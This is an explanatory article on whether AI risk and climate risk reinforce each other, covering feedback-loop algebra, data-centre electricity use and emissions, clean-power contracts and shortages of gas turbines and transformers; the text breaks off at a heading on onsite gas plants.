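# Whether the risks from AI and from climate change feed back on each other

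## What it means for two risks to feed back on each other

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs in data centres, which are buildings full of computer servers, and much of their electricity still comes from power stations that burn coal and gas. Building and running AI therefore adds to the greenhouse gases that warm the planet. Climate change may also affect AI. Heat and drought can interfere with data centres, and governments strained by a harsher climate may regulate AI badly or compete over it more recklessly. If AI worsens climate change and climate change in turn alters the course of AI, the two risks feed back on each other. It is hard to discuss whether this happens, and how strongly, without a few distinctions that writing on the subject often blurs.

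### The two risks

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, sorts the risks from AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use is deliberate harm, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability to loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a system. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, describes systemic risks as broader harms from widespread deployment. They include disruption of the labour market.

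Loss of control has no settled meaning. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, compared existing definitions and found that some require only a loss of reliable oversight, while others require that there be no clear path to regaining control. The choice of definition affects any claimed link with the climate, because a storm that cuts operators off from an automated system for an hour could count as loss of control under a loose definition but not under a strict one.

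Unsafe racing, in which companies or states skimp on testing because they fear that a rival will get there first, also belongs on the list. It is a risk factor, meaning that it makes another kind of catastrophe more likely without being one itself. AI can also be a risk factor. According to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), AI in social media can compromise political decision-making and so worsen the climate crisis, and an arms race over AI can divert resources from other threats to humanity's survival. The paper's diagram of these pathways shows what could influence what, but it doesn't measure those influences.

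Risk from climate change also has parts: the warming itself, the damage it does, and the failure to cut the emissions that cause it. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024), a study of how global crises become entangled, cites warming of about 0.18 °C per decade between 1970 and 2010 and a projection of 0.27 °C per decade for 2010 to 2040. Governments can respond by cutting emissions (mitigation) and by reducing the harm from the warming that occurs (adaptation). AI can affect one without the other. For example, a solar-powered data centre that takes scarce water during a drought has little effect on the global temperature but makes adaptation harder for the town next to it.

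The two categories can overlap. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks collected from earlier classifications, includes the carbon emissions and water use of data centres among the risks of AI. Under that classification, "AI risk worsens climate risk" is true by definition. It is clearer to count emissions only as a climate risk and to ask separately whether they in turn affect AI.

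### One-way effects, loops and common causes

Suppose an oil company uses machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, to find deposits more cheaply. It will probably sell more oil, and burning that oil warms the climate. Unless the warming then changes how somebody builds or uses AI, the effect is one-way and not a feedback, even if it is large and harmful.

In a feedback loop, a change has effects that act back on whatever changed first. For example, the electricity that data centres use causes carbon dioxide emissions, which warm the air and make the servers harder to cool. The extra cooling takes more electricity and causes more emissions. This is a feedback loop even if the extra emissions are very small, and it is reinforcing because the returning effect adds to the original change. If water shortages in a hotter climate instead led companies to cancel some data centres,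 the returning effect would shrink the original change, and the loop would be balancing.

Two risks have a common cause when a third factor raises both and neither affects the other. Rivalry between states is the factor most often suggested. Lawrence and colleagues argue that a contest for leadership in international security could reduce the cooperation governments need to reorganise the energy system. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that competition for "AI supremacy" may undermine safety and governance, because it leads people to present AI as vital to growth and national security, which excuses unsustainable practices. Both risks would then rise together, and an observer could easily think that one was causing the other.

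Confusing correlation with feedback is an old mistake in the study of global risks. The World Economic Forum publishes an annual map with lines between risks that seem related, but Lawrence and colleagues point out that these lines show correlations from surveys, mostly of business leaders, with no causal mechanism behind them. Their own scheme, adapted from ecologists' comparison of thirty kinds of abrupt ecosystem change, separates common stresses, one-way domino effects and feedbacks between systems. The type of connection affects which measures help. If rivalry drives both risks and neither affects the other, easing the rivalry reduces both, but cutting emissions does not make AI safer. If the risks form a loop, weakening any link reduces the whole response.

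However, rivalry can also be part of the system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which a race to develop AI raises tension between states and ends in war. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that climate change might increase conflict over water and other resources or encourage reckless technology development, and that worse international relations could increase AI risk. Together, these ideas suggest that rivalry could link the two risks in a loop, where AI raises tension, tension weakens climate cooperation, the added warming raises tension again, and states push AI harder. Each step is plausible, but both papers describe what might happen without estimating the size of any step, so this rather long chain is a hypothesis.

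### Loop gain

The strength of a loop can be written down with two numbers. Let each extra unit of AI build-out (the construction of data centres, chips and the power supply for them) add *a* units of climate stress, and let each extra unit of climate stress add *b* units of build-out. One trip round the loop then returns *ab* units of build-out for every unit at the start. This product is the loop gain, *g*:

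*g* = *ab*

The returned build-out makes the trip as well, and brings back *g*² units; that brings back *g*³, and so on. For *g* between −1 and 1 the sum settles:

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

The total response is therefore 1/(1 − *g*) times the first push. The unit chosen for climate stress doesn't affect the result. Doubling the unit halves the number of units that build-out adds and doubles the build-out that each one causes, so the product stays the same.

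If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2, then *g* = 0.1. An initial increase of 100 units in build-out adds 50 units of climate stress, which lead to 10 more units of build-out. Those 10 lead to 1 more, that 1 leads to another 0.1, and so on, for a total increase of about 111 units. The feedback adds about 11 per cent to the original increase, and climate stress rises by 55.6 units instead of 50.

If climate damage instead slows construction, with *b* = −0.2 and *g* = −0.1, the same 50 units of stress remove 10 units of build-out. The smaller build-out causes less stress, so 1 unit of build-out returns, and the total settles near 91 units. Climate stress still rises by about 45 units instead of 50, so a weak balancing loop removes only a small part of the harm.

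Climate scientists use the same algebra for the physical climate. For example, carbon dioxide warms the air, warmer air holds more water vapour, and water vapour traps more heat. Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, derives the formula for such cases, though he calls *g* the "feedback factor" and reserves "gain" for the total response, 1/(1 − *g*). He also explains that, contrary to a common misconception, a reinforcing loop runs away only when *g* reaches 1, so that each trip around the loop returns at least as much as went in. Even then, some other process must eventually stop the growth.

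Roe points out that when several feedback loops operate at once, their gains (in the sense of *g*) add up, but their amplifications do not. In his example, one feedback alone would raise a response by 50 per cent and another alone would double it. Their values of *g* are 1/3 and 1/2, which sum to 5/6, so the combined response is six times the original. Adding the two increases would give only two and a half times. The difference is small for weak loops. Two with *g* = 0.05 each give a response 1.11 times the original, almost exactly what adding their increases would give. A handful of minor channels between AI and climate would therefore matter roughly in proportion to their number, unless their total *g* came close to 1.

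The other property is that a feedback's size can only be measured against a reference system, meaning the same system with that feedback switched off. For AI, the natural reference is the build-out that would happen if the climate stayed as it is. A forecast of data-centre demand that already allows for hotter summers includes part of the loop, so anyone who adds the full loop to it counts that part twice. Roe warns that feedbacks calculated against different references are not directly comparable.

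The formula also simplifies by treating *a* and *b* as constants, although a small climate shock and a large one might well push AI in opposite directions, and by leaving out how long the loop takes. A loop that takes thirty years to complete has little bearing on AI policy in the next five. Still, the formula is a useful test for claims of feedback, because anyone making such a claim should be able to say what *a* and *b* stand for and at least whether each is positive or negative. Much of the literature does not do this. Schön and colleagues, for example, describe a reinforcing cycle in which concentrated corporate power weakens regulation, and weak regulation intensifies market competition. They support their framework with a narrative literature review and six interviews, which they present as illustration rather than empirical evidence. Their cycle also does not include a change in the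 climate, so it is not a loop between climate and AI.

### More data centres and more danger

A feedback loop in AI build-out does not necessarily create one in AI danger. The sums above count physical things, while danger depends on what the AI systems can do, who uses them and how well people supervise them. A thousand extra servers might train a more capable and less predictable model, answer routine customer enquiries or run safety tests. Estimating the effect on danger therefore also requires the added danger per unit of build-out, which may not be constant or even always positive.

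Climate stress could also make AI more dangerous even if companies built no more data centres, for instance if a dispute over water ended talks on AI safety between two governments. An analysis that looked only for a loop in build-out would miss this effect. The effect would form a loop only if greater danger from AI also worsened the climate, perhaps through a conflict that stopped cooperation on emissions. Evidence that hotter summers raise the electricity use of data centres is therefore little help in judging the risk of loss of control, and evidence that climate stress damages diplomacy is little help in predicting how many data centres companies will build.

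### How AI changes emissions

Researchers have studied how AI affects climate change more than how climate change affects AI. They usually divide AI's effects into three categories, which Lynn Kaack and co-authors published in 2022.

The first category in their scheme, computing, covers the emissions from generating the electricity that AI uses and the embodied emissions from making the chips, servers and buildings. The second, applications, covers the direct results of using AI for a task. A program that forecasts the output of wind farms can help a grid burn less gas, while one that speeds up oil exploration can raise emissions. The third, system-wide change, covers what happens when AI alters habits, prices and infrastructure. Self-driving cars might use less fuel per kilometre and still raise emissions if people travel further. That extra use is called a rebound, and it can cancel part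 or all of a saving.

Kaack and co-authors expected that the effects that are easiest to measure are probably not the largest. A meter can record a data centre's electricity use, but no instrument can identify the journeys people make only because they have self-driving cars. Felippa Amanta and Charlie Wilson of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute also include system-wide effects that are not primarily about energy, such as cyberattacks that undermine trust in low-carbon technology and climate misinformation generated by AI. Both are possible, but they are hard to convert into tonnes of carbon dioxide and therefore hard to include in *a*.

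A gigawatt (GW) measures power, the rate at which something uses electricity at a given moment. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the amount used over a period. A data centre that draws 1 GW without interruption uses 8.76 TWh in a year. The two units are easy to mix up. Schön and colleagues, for example, cite a projection of 171 to 219 GW for the world's data centres in 2030 as "total annual electricity demand", although a yearly total would be in units of energy, such as TWh.

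Carbon intensity is the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity or, for a whole economy, per unit of output. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, roughly the level of an efficient gas plant, generating 8.76 TWh emits about 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 0.44 million tonnes at 50 grams. Emissions from the same building with the same servers can therefore differ eightfold, depending on what generates its power.

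### The channels

AI and climate change could influence each other through seven channels. Only two of these, physical damage and political strain, are said to run from climate change back to AI, so any feedback loop must include at least one of them.

- Power demand: AI worsens climate change, because data centres use electricity that comes partly from fossil fuels.
- Shared supplies: AI worsens climate change, by competing with clean energy for equipment, minerals and fuels.
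- Rivalry between states: a common cause that worsens both risks, and possibly a link in a loop if either risk intensifies the rivalry.
- AI applications: AI affects emissions in both directions, since it can make clean and polluting activities cheaper alike.
- Economic growth: disputed. Faster growth from AI could raise emissions, or it could pay for cleaner technology and speed up its invention.
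- Physical climate damage: heat, drought and storms slow the AI build-out or make it more expensive (balancing), though extra cooling also raises its electricity use (reinforcing).
- Political strain: climate change makes AI more dangerous, by increasing conflict and weakening the cooperation that safety requires.

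## How computing becomes emissions

Power demand is the best measured of the seven channels. Researchers agree on how electricity use leads to emissions but disagree about how hard the chips run and which power stations meet the extra demand.

### From chips to tonnes

The calculation starts with the number of chips in a data center and the power each one draws at full load, including its share of the memory and networking equipment around it. The International Energy Agency expects that by 2027 a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Almost all of this electricity ends up as heat, and removing the heat takes more electricity. Engineers measure this and other overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power entering the whole building divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.25, cooling and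 other overheads take a quarter of a watt for every watt of computing. Hotter weather tends to raise the ratio, so a warmer climate can increase the electricity needed for the same computing.

Chips also spend part of the year idle or below full power. The load factor is the average power draw as a share of the maximum. Multiplying by the hours in a year gives the energy used, and multiplying that by carbon intensity gives the emissions:

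emissions = *N* × *p* × PUE × *u* × 8,760 × *c*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *p* the power per chip in kilowatts, *u* the load factor and *c* the carbon intensity in kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a campus has 500,000 chips that draw 1.6 kilowatts each. The computing equipment draws 800 megawatts, and with a PUE of 1.25 the whole campus draws 1 gigawatt. At a load factor of 80 per cent, it uses 1 gigawatt × 0.8 × 8,760 hours = 7,008 gigawatt-hours in a year, or about 7 terawatt-hours.

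The carbon intensity depends on the fuel and on how efficiently the plant turns its energy into electricity. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's body for assessing climate science, gives default values of 56.1 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule of natural gas and 94.6 per gigajoule of ordinary hard coal. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so a gas plant that is 50 per cent efficient must burn 7.2 megajoules of gas to generate one kilowatt-hour, which releases about 400 grams of carbon dioxide. A coal plant that is 38 per cent efficient burns about 9.5 megajoules and releases about 900 grams.

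The campus therefore emits about 2.8 million tonnes a year on gas and 6.3 million on coal. Few campuses run on a single fuel, so the table also includes average figures for national grids from *Code, carbon, kilowatts*, a study by the German insurer Allianz.

| Source of electricity | Grams of CO₂ per kWh | Million tonnes a year for 7 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Coal plant | 900 | 6.3 |
| Chinese grid, average | 526 | 3.7 |
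| Gas plant | 400 | 2.8 |
| US grid, average | 384 | 2.7 |
| Norwegian or Swedish grid, average | under 30 | about 0.2 or less |

### Electricity use now and in 2030

The world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, which expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3 per cent of global demand. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their use grew by 17 per cent that year, while total electricity demand grew by 3 per cent. Use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent.

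The totals include data centres that mostly handle email, video and company records. In *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) projects that the electricity use of AI-focused data centres will triple by 2030, while that of conventional ones will rise by 40 per cent. Given totals of 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030, those growth rates imply that AI-focused data centres used about 170 TWh in 2025, a third of the total, and will use about 510 TWh in 2030, slightly more than half. The split only approximates AI's share, because conventional data centres also run some AI, but it implies that attributing all data-centre emissions to AI currently overstates AI's share about threefold.

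The IEA's main annual report, *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published on 19 November 2026, gives a slightly higher projection. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports it as 1,000 TWh in 2030, with AI-focused facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase. The projection comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, which follows the direction of governments' current and proposed policies. The IEA says it would be higher without shortages of chips and power equipment.

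This growth is happening even though AI is rapidly becoming more efficient. The IEA finds that energy use per AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year, and a simple text query now typically uses less electricity than running a television for the same length of time. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use. But people are running many more tasks, and making a video or having an AI agent do a long task can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. If energy per task fell tenfold in a year when total electricity use rose by half, companies would have run the equivalent of fifteen times as many of the same tasks. Total electricity use would fall only if efficiency improved faster than demand grew, and so far demand has grown faster.

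Capacity figures need more care than energy figures. The IEA uses satellite images to track 93 purpose-built AI data centres. Their capacity had reached 17 GW in September 2026 and would be about 50 GW if developers finished them all. The world's data centres have a total capacity of about 120 GW. The 17 GW is easy to mistake for this total, and Mint, an Indian newspaper, calls it "global datacentre capacity" shortly before giving the correct figure of 120 GW.

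A load factor of 80 per cent is high for the industry as a whole. Its use of 485 TWh in a year is an average draw of 55 GW, or 46 per cent of its 120 GW capacity. (The capacity figure is more recent than the energy figure, so the true share was probably somewhat higher.) One reason the share is low is that operators fill new buildings with servers gradually and often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first. At a load factor of 46 per cent, the 1 GW campus would use 4 TWh a year and emit 1.6 million tonnes if it ran on gas. Emissions estimated only from a project's announced size in gigawatts could therefore be nearly twice the actual amount.

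### The fuels behind the growth

The *Outlook* projects that data-centre emissions will rise by 70 per cent by 2030. Emissions rise less than electricity use, which doubles, because the average carbon intensity of that electricity falls by about 15 per cent. In the IEA's earlier projection, emissions reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035, twice the current level and about 2 per cent of emissions from the world's electricity sector.

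The IEA and United Nations University estimates of current emissions are fairly close. Allianz says its total for 2025 is 57 per cent above the IEA's, which implies an IEA figure of about 182 million tonnes. The Associated Press reports that the United Nations University study estimated 189 million tonnes from 448 TWh of electricity. If the IEA's figure grew by 70 per cent, it would be about 310 million tonnes in 2030.

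The global average combines very different national plans. According to Mint's account of the *Outlook*, gas will supply about 60 per cent of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States in 2030, and coal about half in China. In the European Union, renewables will supply nearly 70 per cent of data centres' electricity. If gas emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour and coal 900, gas alone adds 240 grams to the average kilowatt-hour in the United States, and coal adds about 450 in China. A data centre in China would therefore emit more per kilowatt-hour than one in the United States, even though it would use more renewable power.

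American developers had plans for about 180 GW of new gas plants for data centres in August 2026. UA.News' *Data center emissions may rise 70% by 2030* notes that the European Union's entire gas capacity is only slightly larger. Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers* reports that the *Outlook* counted 11 GW of such plans in Canada and 4 GW in the rest of the world.

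Most of these plants haven't been built, and many probably never will be. Developers like onsite gas because a grid connection can take years, but they must also wait for turbines. In June, Kauf counted 47 GW of onsite gas projects for American data centres, some of them only proposals. Techstrong's *Big Tech Was Green Until AI Needed a Few More Gigawatts* (2026) put all announced onsite generation at about 90 GW, of which about 2 GW was operating. Satellite images show land clearing or construction at around a fifth of the gas projects the IEA tracks. The agency expects that 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

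Onsite plants need spare generators to be reliable, and the IEA estimates that developers must build 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the data centre demands. The 15 to 27 GW of plant could therefore serve roughly 9 to 21 GW of demand. Meeting this demand at a load factor of 80 per cent would emit about 25 to 58 million tonnes a year. If developers built all 180 GW and used them in the same way, the total would be 300 to 390 million tonnes, about twice the current emissions of all the world's data centres. Both estimates assume efficient plants, but small onsite turbines often burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour, so emissions could be higher for the same demand.

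### A count of individual buildings

Data-centre operators rarely publish how much electricity each site uses, so a Harvard team led by Gianluca Guidi, with Francesca Dominici as senior author, estimated it in a study published in *Nature Sustainability* on 16 November 2026. *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers*, Brownstein's account for the university, describes the method. The team identified 403 of the largest American data centres from satellite images and estimated each one's electricity use between May 2024 and April 2025 under several assumptions about how hard it was running. The researchers then used government data on the power plants in each region's grid to attribute emissions to each site. They also had figures from a private company for the buildings' floor area and maximum permitted power, according to Connecticut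 Public's *Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds* (2026).

The 403 data centres used about 82 TWh (68 to 99 TWh, depending on the assumed load), or 1.8 per cent of American electricity. Fossil fuels generated 54 per cent of the electricity they used, mainly gas (38 per cent) and coal (15 per cent). The emissions came to 25.7 million metric tons. Many news reports gave 28.3 million tons because they used the American short ton of 907 kilograms. Borenstein and McDermott (2026), in *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*, give both figures and compare the emissions with Denmark's.

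The result agrees reasonably well with the emission factors used above. Dividing 25.7 million tonnes by 82 TWh gives 313 grams per kilowatt-hour. With 38 per cent gas at 400 grams and 15 per cent coal at 900, the figure would be 287, and older, less efficient plants would cause a gap of about this size. Both figures are below the American average in Allianz's study, which is consistent with the team's finding that only about a quarter of the electricity was used in regions with dirtier grids than average.

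The claim that emissions are two to three times higher than earlier estimates relies on a comparison with an estimate for 2018. Much of the difference is therefore probably growth over more than six years, although Connecticut Public's headline might suggest that earlier researchers had missed some emissions.

The new total is also far below another recent estimate from Harvard. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024), a preprint by researchers at Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, covered 2,132 data centres between September 2023 and August 2024. Wisconsin Energy Institute's *AI’s emissions are about to skyrocket even further* gives the preprint's total as 105 million tonnes, four times the new figure. The larger sample explains part of the gap but perhaps not all of it. The preprint's total is about 49,000 tonnes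 per data centre, against 64,000 for the 403 in the new study. If those 403 are among the largest in the country, their emissions should exceed the average by much more than 30 per cent. The two studies probably also rest on different assumptions about how much electricity a building of a given size uses.

Guidi says the new total is a minimum. The sample is incomplete, and Common Dreams' *'Red Flag': Data Centers Emit as Much Climate Pollution as Denmark* points out that the study also leaves out refrigerants and off-grid power plants, such as the one at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. Can Hankendi of Boston University, who was not involved in the study, told the Boston radio station WBUR that the assumptions were reasonable and the results were "ballpark numbers". The study is good evidence for the scale of emissions from large American data centres just before much of the current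 build-out. But these data centres also run ordinary cloud services, so the study doesn't measure AI's emissions separately.

### Average and marginal emissions

The Harvard team gave each data centre a share of its region's average emissions. That is a fair way to divide responsibility for a year's pollution, but it doesn't show how much less pollution there would have been without the data centre. Working that out requires the marginal emissions, which are those that the extra demand causes.

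A grid that gets 60 per cent of its electricity from wind, solar and nuclear power and the rest from gas might have an average carbon intensity of 160 grams per kilowatt-hour. If a new data centre connects, gas plants supply the extra electricity, because wind and solar output depends on the weather and the nuclear plants are already running at full power. Each extra kilowatt-hour then causes 400 grams of emissions, two and a half times the average. On a grid that gets most of its electricity from coal but uses gas to meet changes in demand, each extra kilowatt-hour would cause less than the average. If gas plants had supplied all of the 82 TWh in the Harvard study, emissions would have been about 33 million tonnes instead of 25.7 million.

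Over several years, a data centre's marginal emissions also depend on which power plants utilities build or keep open in response. A data centre that leads a utility to build a wind farm has lower marginal emissions than one that leads it to build a gas plant or keep an old coal plant open. This longer-term figure is the relevant one for the connection between AI and climate risk, since data centres and power plants both last for many years. It is also harder to estimate, because nobody can observe what the utility would have built otherwise.

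The same difficulty affects optimistic readings of global forecasts, because data centres can add emissions even while total emissions from power generation fall. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report* summarises an IEA forecast in which renewables, gas and nuclear power meet all additional electricity demand over the next five years, while emissions from power generation fall. If the new solar farms would have been built without the data centres, their output could have replaced coal, and emissions would have fallen further.

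### What a clean-power contract changes

Technology companies can buy clean electricity through power purchase agreements, and they report two figures for the emissions from the electricity they use. Computing's *Built at any cost* explains that the location-based figure applies the average carbon intensity of the local grid, while the market-based figure reflects the electricity the company has bought by contract. If the contracts cover a year's consumption with clean power, the market-based figure can be close to zero.

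The timing of supply and demand can make that zero misleading. Suppose the 1 GW campus uses 7 TWh spread evenly over the year and its owner buys the same amount from a solar farm. The farm produces nothing at night, so perhaps 40 per cent of the campus's electricity comes from it directly. The other 4.2 TWh comes from the grid, and generating it from gas would emit about 1.7 million tonnes. The farm also sends 4.2 TWh of surplus power to other customers during the day. This cuts emissions by a similar amount if it replaces gas, but by very little if the grid already has more solar power at midday than it can use. Matching supply and demand hour by hour would avoid this problem, but it is more expensive.

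A separate problem is additionality, which is whether a contract gives the grid clean power it would otherwise lack. A contract with a solar farm that could not have got a loan without it does. But if a company buys the output of a nuclear plant that has been running for decades, the same clean power goes to a different customer, and the previous customer may turn to gas. Kauf notes that the technology industry is the largest corporate buyer of renewable power through such agreements and has also led the way in contracts with existing nuclear plants. A contract with an old plant may still be additional if the plant would otherwise have closed.

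Clarity AI, which supplies sustainability data to investors, argues that low market-based emissions figures hide a real climate risk from those investors. The figures show which companies pay for clean power, but they are a poor guide to how much gas a grid burns because of a new data centre.

### The large technology companies

A company's reported emissions can fall even as its electricity use rises. In 2025, Google's electricity demand rose by 37 per cent while its operational emissions fell by 2 per cent, partly because it bought clean energy, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's account of the company's environmental report. If these emissions came entirely from electricity, emissions per kilowatt-hour would have fallen by more than a quarter in a year. Power grids don't usually become cleaner that fast, so clean energy contracts probably account for much of the fall. Google's supply-chain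 emissions rose by 25 per cent.

In 2021 Google set a goal of halving its emissions from their 2019 level by 2030 and neutralising the rest. Meta aims for net-zero emissions in the same year, meaning it would cancel out whatever it still emits. Microsoft promised in 2020 to remove more carbon dioxide than it emits by 2030. Its emissions instead rose to 23.4 per cent above their 2020 level, according to its 2025 sustainability report.

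Amazon has a later target of net-zero emissions by 2040. It reported a footprint of 80.85 million tonnes for 2025, but that includes its warehouses and deliveries, so it can't be compared with figures for data centres alone. Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers* instead estimates emissions from about 6,700 data centres worldwide by applying regional electricity mixes. By that calculation, Amazon's cloud business emits more than any other operator.

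Climate Action Against Disinformation, an advocacy group, found that the electricity use of the biggest technology companies rose by 240 per cent between 2022 and 2025, and Borenstein and McDermott report that these companies are failing to reach their climate goals. The 240 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with Google's figures. Google says its largest annual increase ever was 37 per cent, and three years of growth at that rate would total 157 per cent. Other companies may have grown much faster, or the group may have counted something different. Electricity use is clearly rising, though, and companies whose use is growing this quickly would probably have to rely heavily on contracts and carbon removal to meet targets for 2030.

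### Emissions from making the equipment

Running a data centre on clean electricity does not reduce its embodied emissions, which come from making its chips, servers and concrete. Allianz puts these at 66 million tonnes in 2025, or 23 per cent of a total footprint of 286 million tonnes. Electricity accounts for 218 million tonnes, and fuel that the operators burn themselves accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total.

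Embodied emissions, such as those from manufacturing chips, explain about two-thirds of the gap between Allianz's total and the IEA's, assuming that the IEA counted only electricity. Most of the rest comes from Allianz's higher estimate for electricity. The embodied share of emissions is likely to grow as power becomes cleaner, especially since AI companies replace their chips every few years. On a grid as clean as Sweden's, manufacturing could easily account for most of a data centre's footprint.

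### Small in total, large in some places

These numbers are small by global standards. Even in 2035, data centres would account for about 2 per cent of emissions from electricity generation, which is only one of several sources of emissions. The IEA also studied share prices and found no sign that investors expect AI to lift the energy sector as a whole, because AI's demand is too small.

The direct effect on temperature is smaller still. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 °C. Ten years of emissions at 350 million tonnes a year would therefore add less than 0.002 °C. A feedback loop that depended only on this warming would need an extremely strong response from the climate's side to matter.

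The growth looks more serious against national targets. About 80 per cent of data-centre capacity is in China, the United States and the European Union, which need to cut emissions steeply for the world to limit warming. The Center for Biological Diversity, an American environmental group, calculated that if AI's growth relies on fossil fuels as expected, all other users of electricity in the United States would have to increase their emissions cuts by 60 per cent to meet the country's climate target for 2035. If renewables powered the growth, AI would take up only 4 per cent of the emissions that the target allows the power sector. The group campaigns against fossil fuels, and its result depends on a projection of rapid growth, but the gap between its two cases shows how much the choice of power plants matters. The United States has also left the Paris agreement, under which it set the target,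 so no one is under much pressure to make the additional cuts.

Smaller countries can face the same problem sooner. Data centres used 23 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2025, according to Techstrong, so how they are powered already affects national emissions.

Governments have so far responded mainly with voluntary measures. At the UN climate talks in Antalya in November 2026, Turkey and the International Telecommunication Union launched a pledge to run data centres on clean power and disclose more about their environmental effects. Al Gore, the former US vice-president and climate campaigner, told the Associated Press that he worries less than others about AI's emissions, partly because he expects AI to help cut emissions elsewhere. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, said at the launch that "claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now", according to the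 Los Angeles Times.

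## Competition for power equipment and clean electricity

A data centre that runs entirely on clean electricity can still raise emissions, because the wind farm that supplies it might otherwise have supplied somebody else. Economists call this crowding out. The opposite effect, pull-forward, occurs when a technology company's contract finances a power plant that nobody would otherwise have built, or helps make a new technology cheaper for later buyers. AI does more harm to the climate than its own emissions indicate if crowding out is stronger, and less if pull-forward is stronger.

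### How crowding out works

Crowding out depends on supply being slow to grow. A developer can build a data centre in one or two years, but the equipment and connections it needs usually take longer. Most of the waiting times in the table come from *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a special report for the IEA (Spencer and Singh, 2026), and the figure for transmission lines comes from an earlier IEA report.

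| Item | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbine | about 5 years |
| New transmission line in a rich country | 4 to 8 years |
| Grid connection | up to 5 to 10 years in many places |

Waits for transformers and cables doubled in three years, according to the IEA. Transformers change the voltage of electricity. Wind farms, factories and car-charging stations all need them, so a shortage delays clean energy as well as data centres.

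The second factor is a buyer who will pay more than others for speed. Electricity is a small part of the cost of a data centre, and a company with billions of dollars of chips waiting for power may lose more from a year's delay than from an expensive electricity contract. A household choosing between a heat pump and a gas boiler cares much more about the price of electricity.

Suppose a region can add at most 10 TWh of clean electricity a year, at any price. The local utility wants all of it for new heat pumps, electric cars and factories, and will pay up to $60 per megawatt-hour. With no rival bidder, it pays the generators' cost of $50. Then a data-centre company willing to pay $90 bids for 6 TWh. The price rises to $60, the most the utility will pay, and the company gets its 6 TWh. The utility gets the other 4 TWh and pays $40 million more for them than it would have without the competing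 bid.

The utility's customers still need another 6 TWh. If it comes from gas plants that emit 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, emissions rise by 2.4 million tonnes a year, although the data centre reports none. Emissions could rise even more if high prices led households to keep their gas boilers. A heat pump delivers about three units of heat per unit of electricity, so 6 TWh could have replaced 18 TWh of heat from boilers. Boilers that are 90 per cent efficient emit about 4 million tonnes to produce that much heat.

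The outcome is different if supply can grow. If the data centre's contract lets developers build plants that supply 6 TWh, and they could not otherwise have financed them, the utility gets its full 10 TWh. If the new plants supply 8 TWh, the utility has 2 TWh to spare. How much each contract crowds out other buyers therefore depends on how much extra clean supply it causes.

### The shortage of gas turbines

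The shortage of gas turbines is the best documented. Orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA. Utility Dive's *5 year waits and rising costs* reports a similar increase, from 58.2 GW in 2024 to 100.3 GW in 2025. The leading manufacturers can make only 50 to 60 GW a year.

One of them, GE Vernova, had 116 GW under contract by the summer of 2026 and was quoting delivery in 2031 (Jaffe, 2026). Some of that demand may never materialise, because only 53 GW were firm orders. The other 63 GW were reservations for places in the production queue (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026), which buyers who fear a long wait have a reason to make early. The company plans to raise its output from 20 GW a year in 2026 to 30 GW in 2030, so the supply of turbines is fixed only in the short run. Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* cites a Wood Mackenzie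 forecast that turbines will cost almost three times as much in 2027 as in 2019.

Data centres are only partly responsible. Spencer and Singh find that buyers outside the United States placed nearly 60 per cent of the orders in 2025, mostly for reasons other than data centres. American buyers ordered about 54 GW. Around a tenth of this was to power data centres directly, and another 24 GW was for states with many data centres or rapid growth in their number. These figures imply a world total of about 130 GW, which is higher than Utility Dive's figure. They also imply that data centres accounted for at least 4 per cent of orders worldwide, and for a little over a fifth if they caused every order in those states.

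Their share of the increase could be larger. The IEA's figures indicate that total orders rose by 70 per cent and orders outside the United States by a third. If so, American orders must have almost tripled and made up nearly two-thirds of the growth.

The turbine shortage's effect on emissions is less clear. A country that can't get turbines may run its coal plants for longer, or it may build solar farms and batteries instead, in which case the shortage would reduce emissions. A shortage of transformers is more clearly harmful because clean power plants need them too.

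### Onsite gas plants

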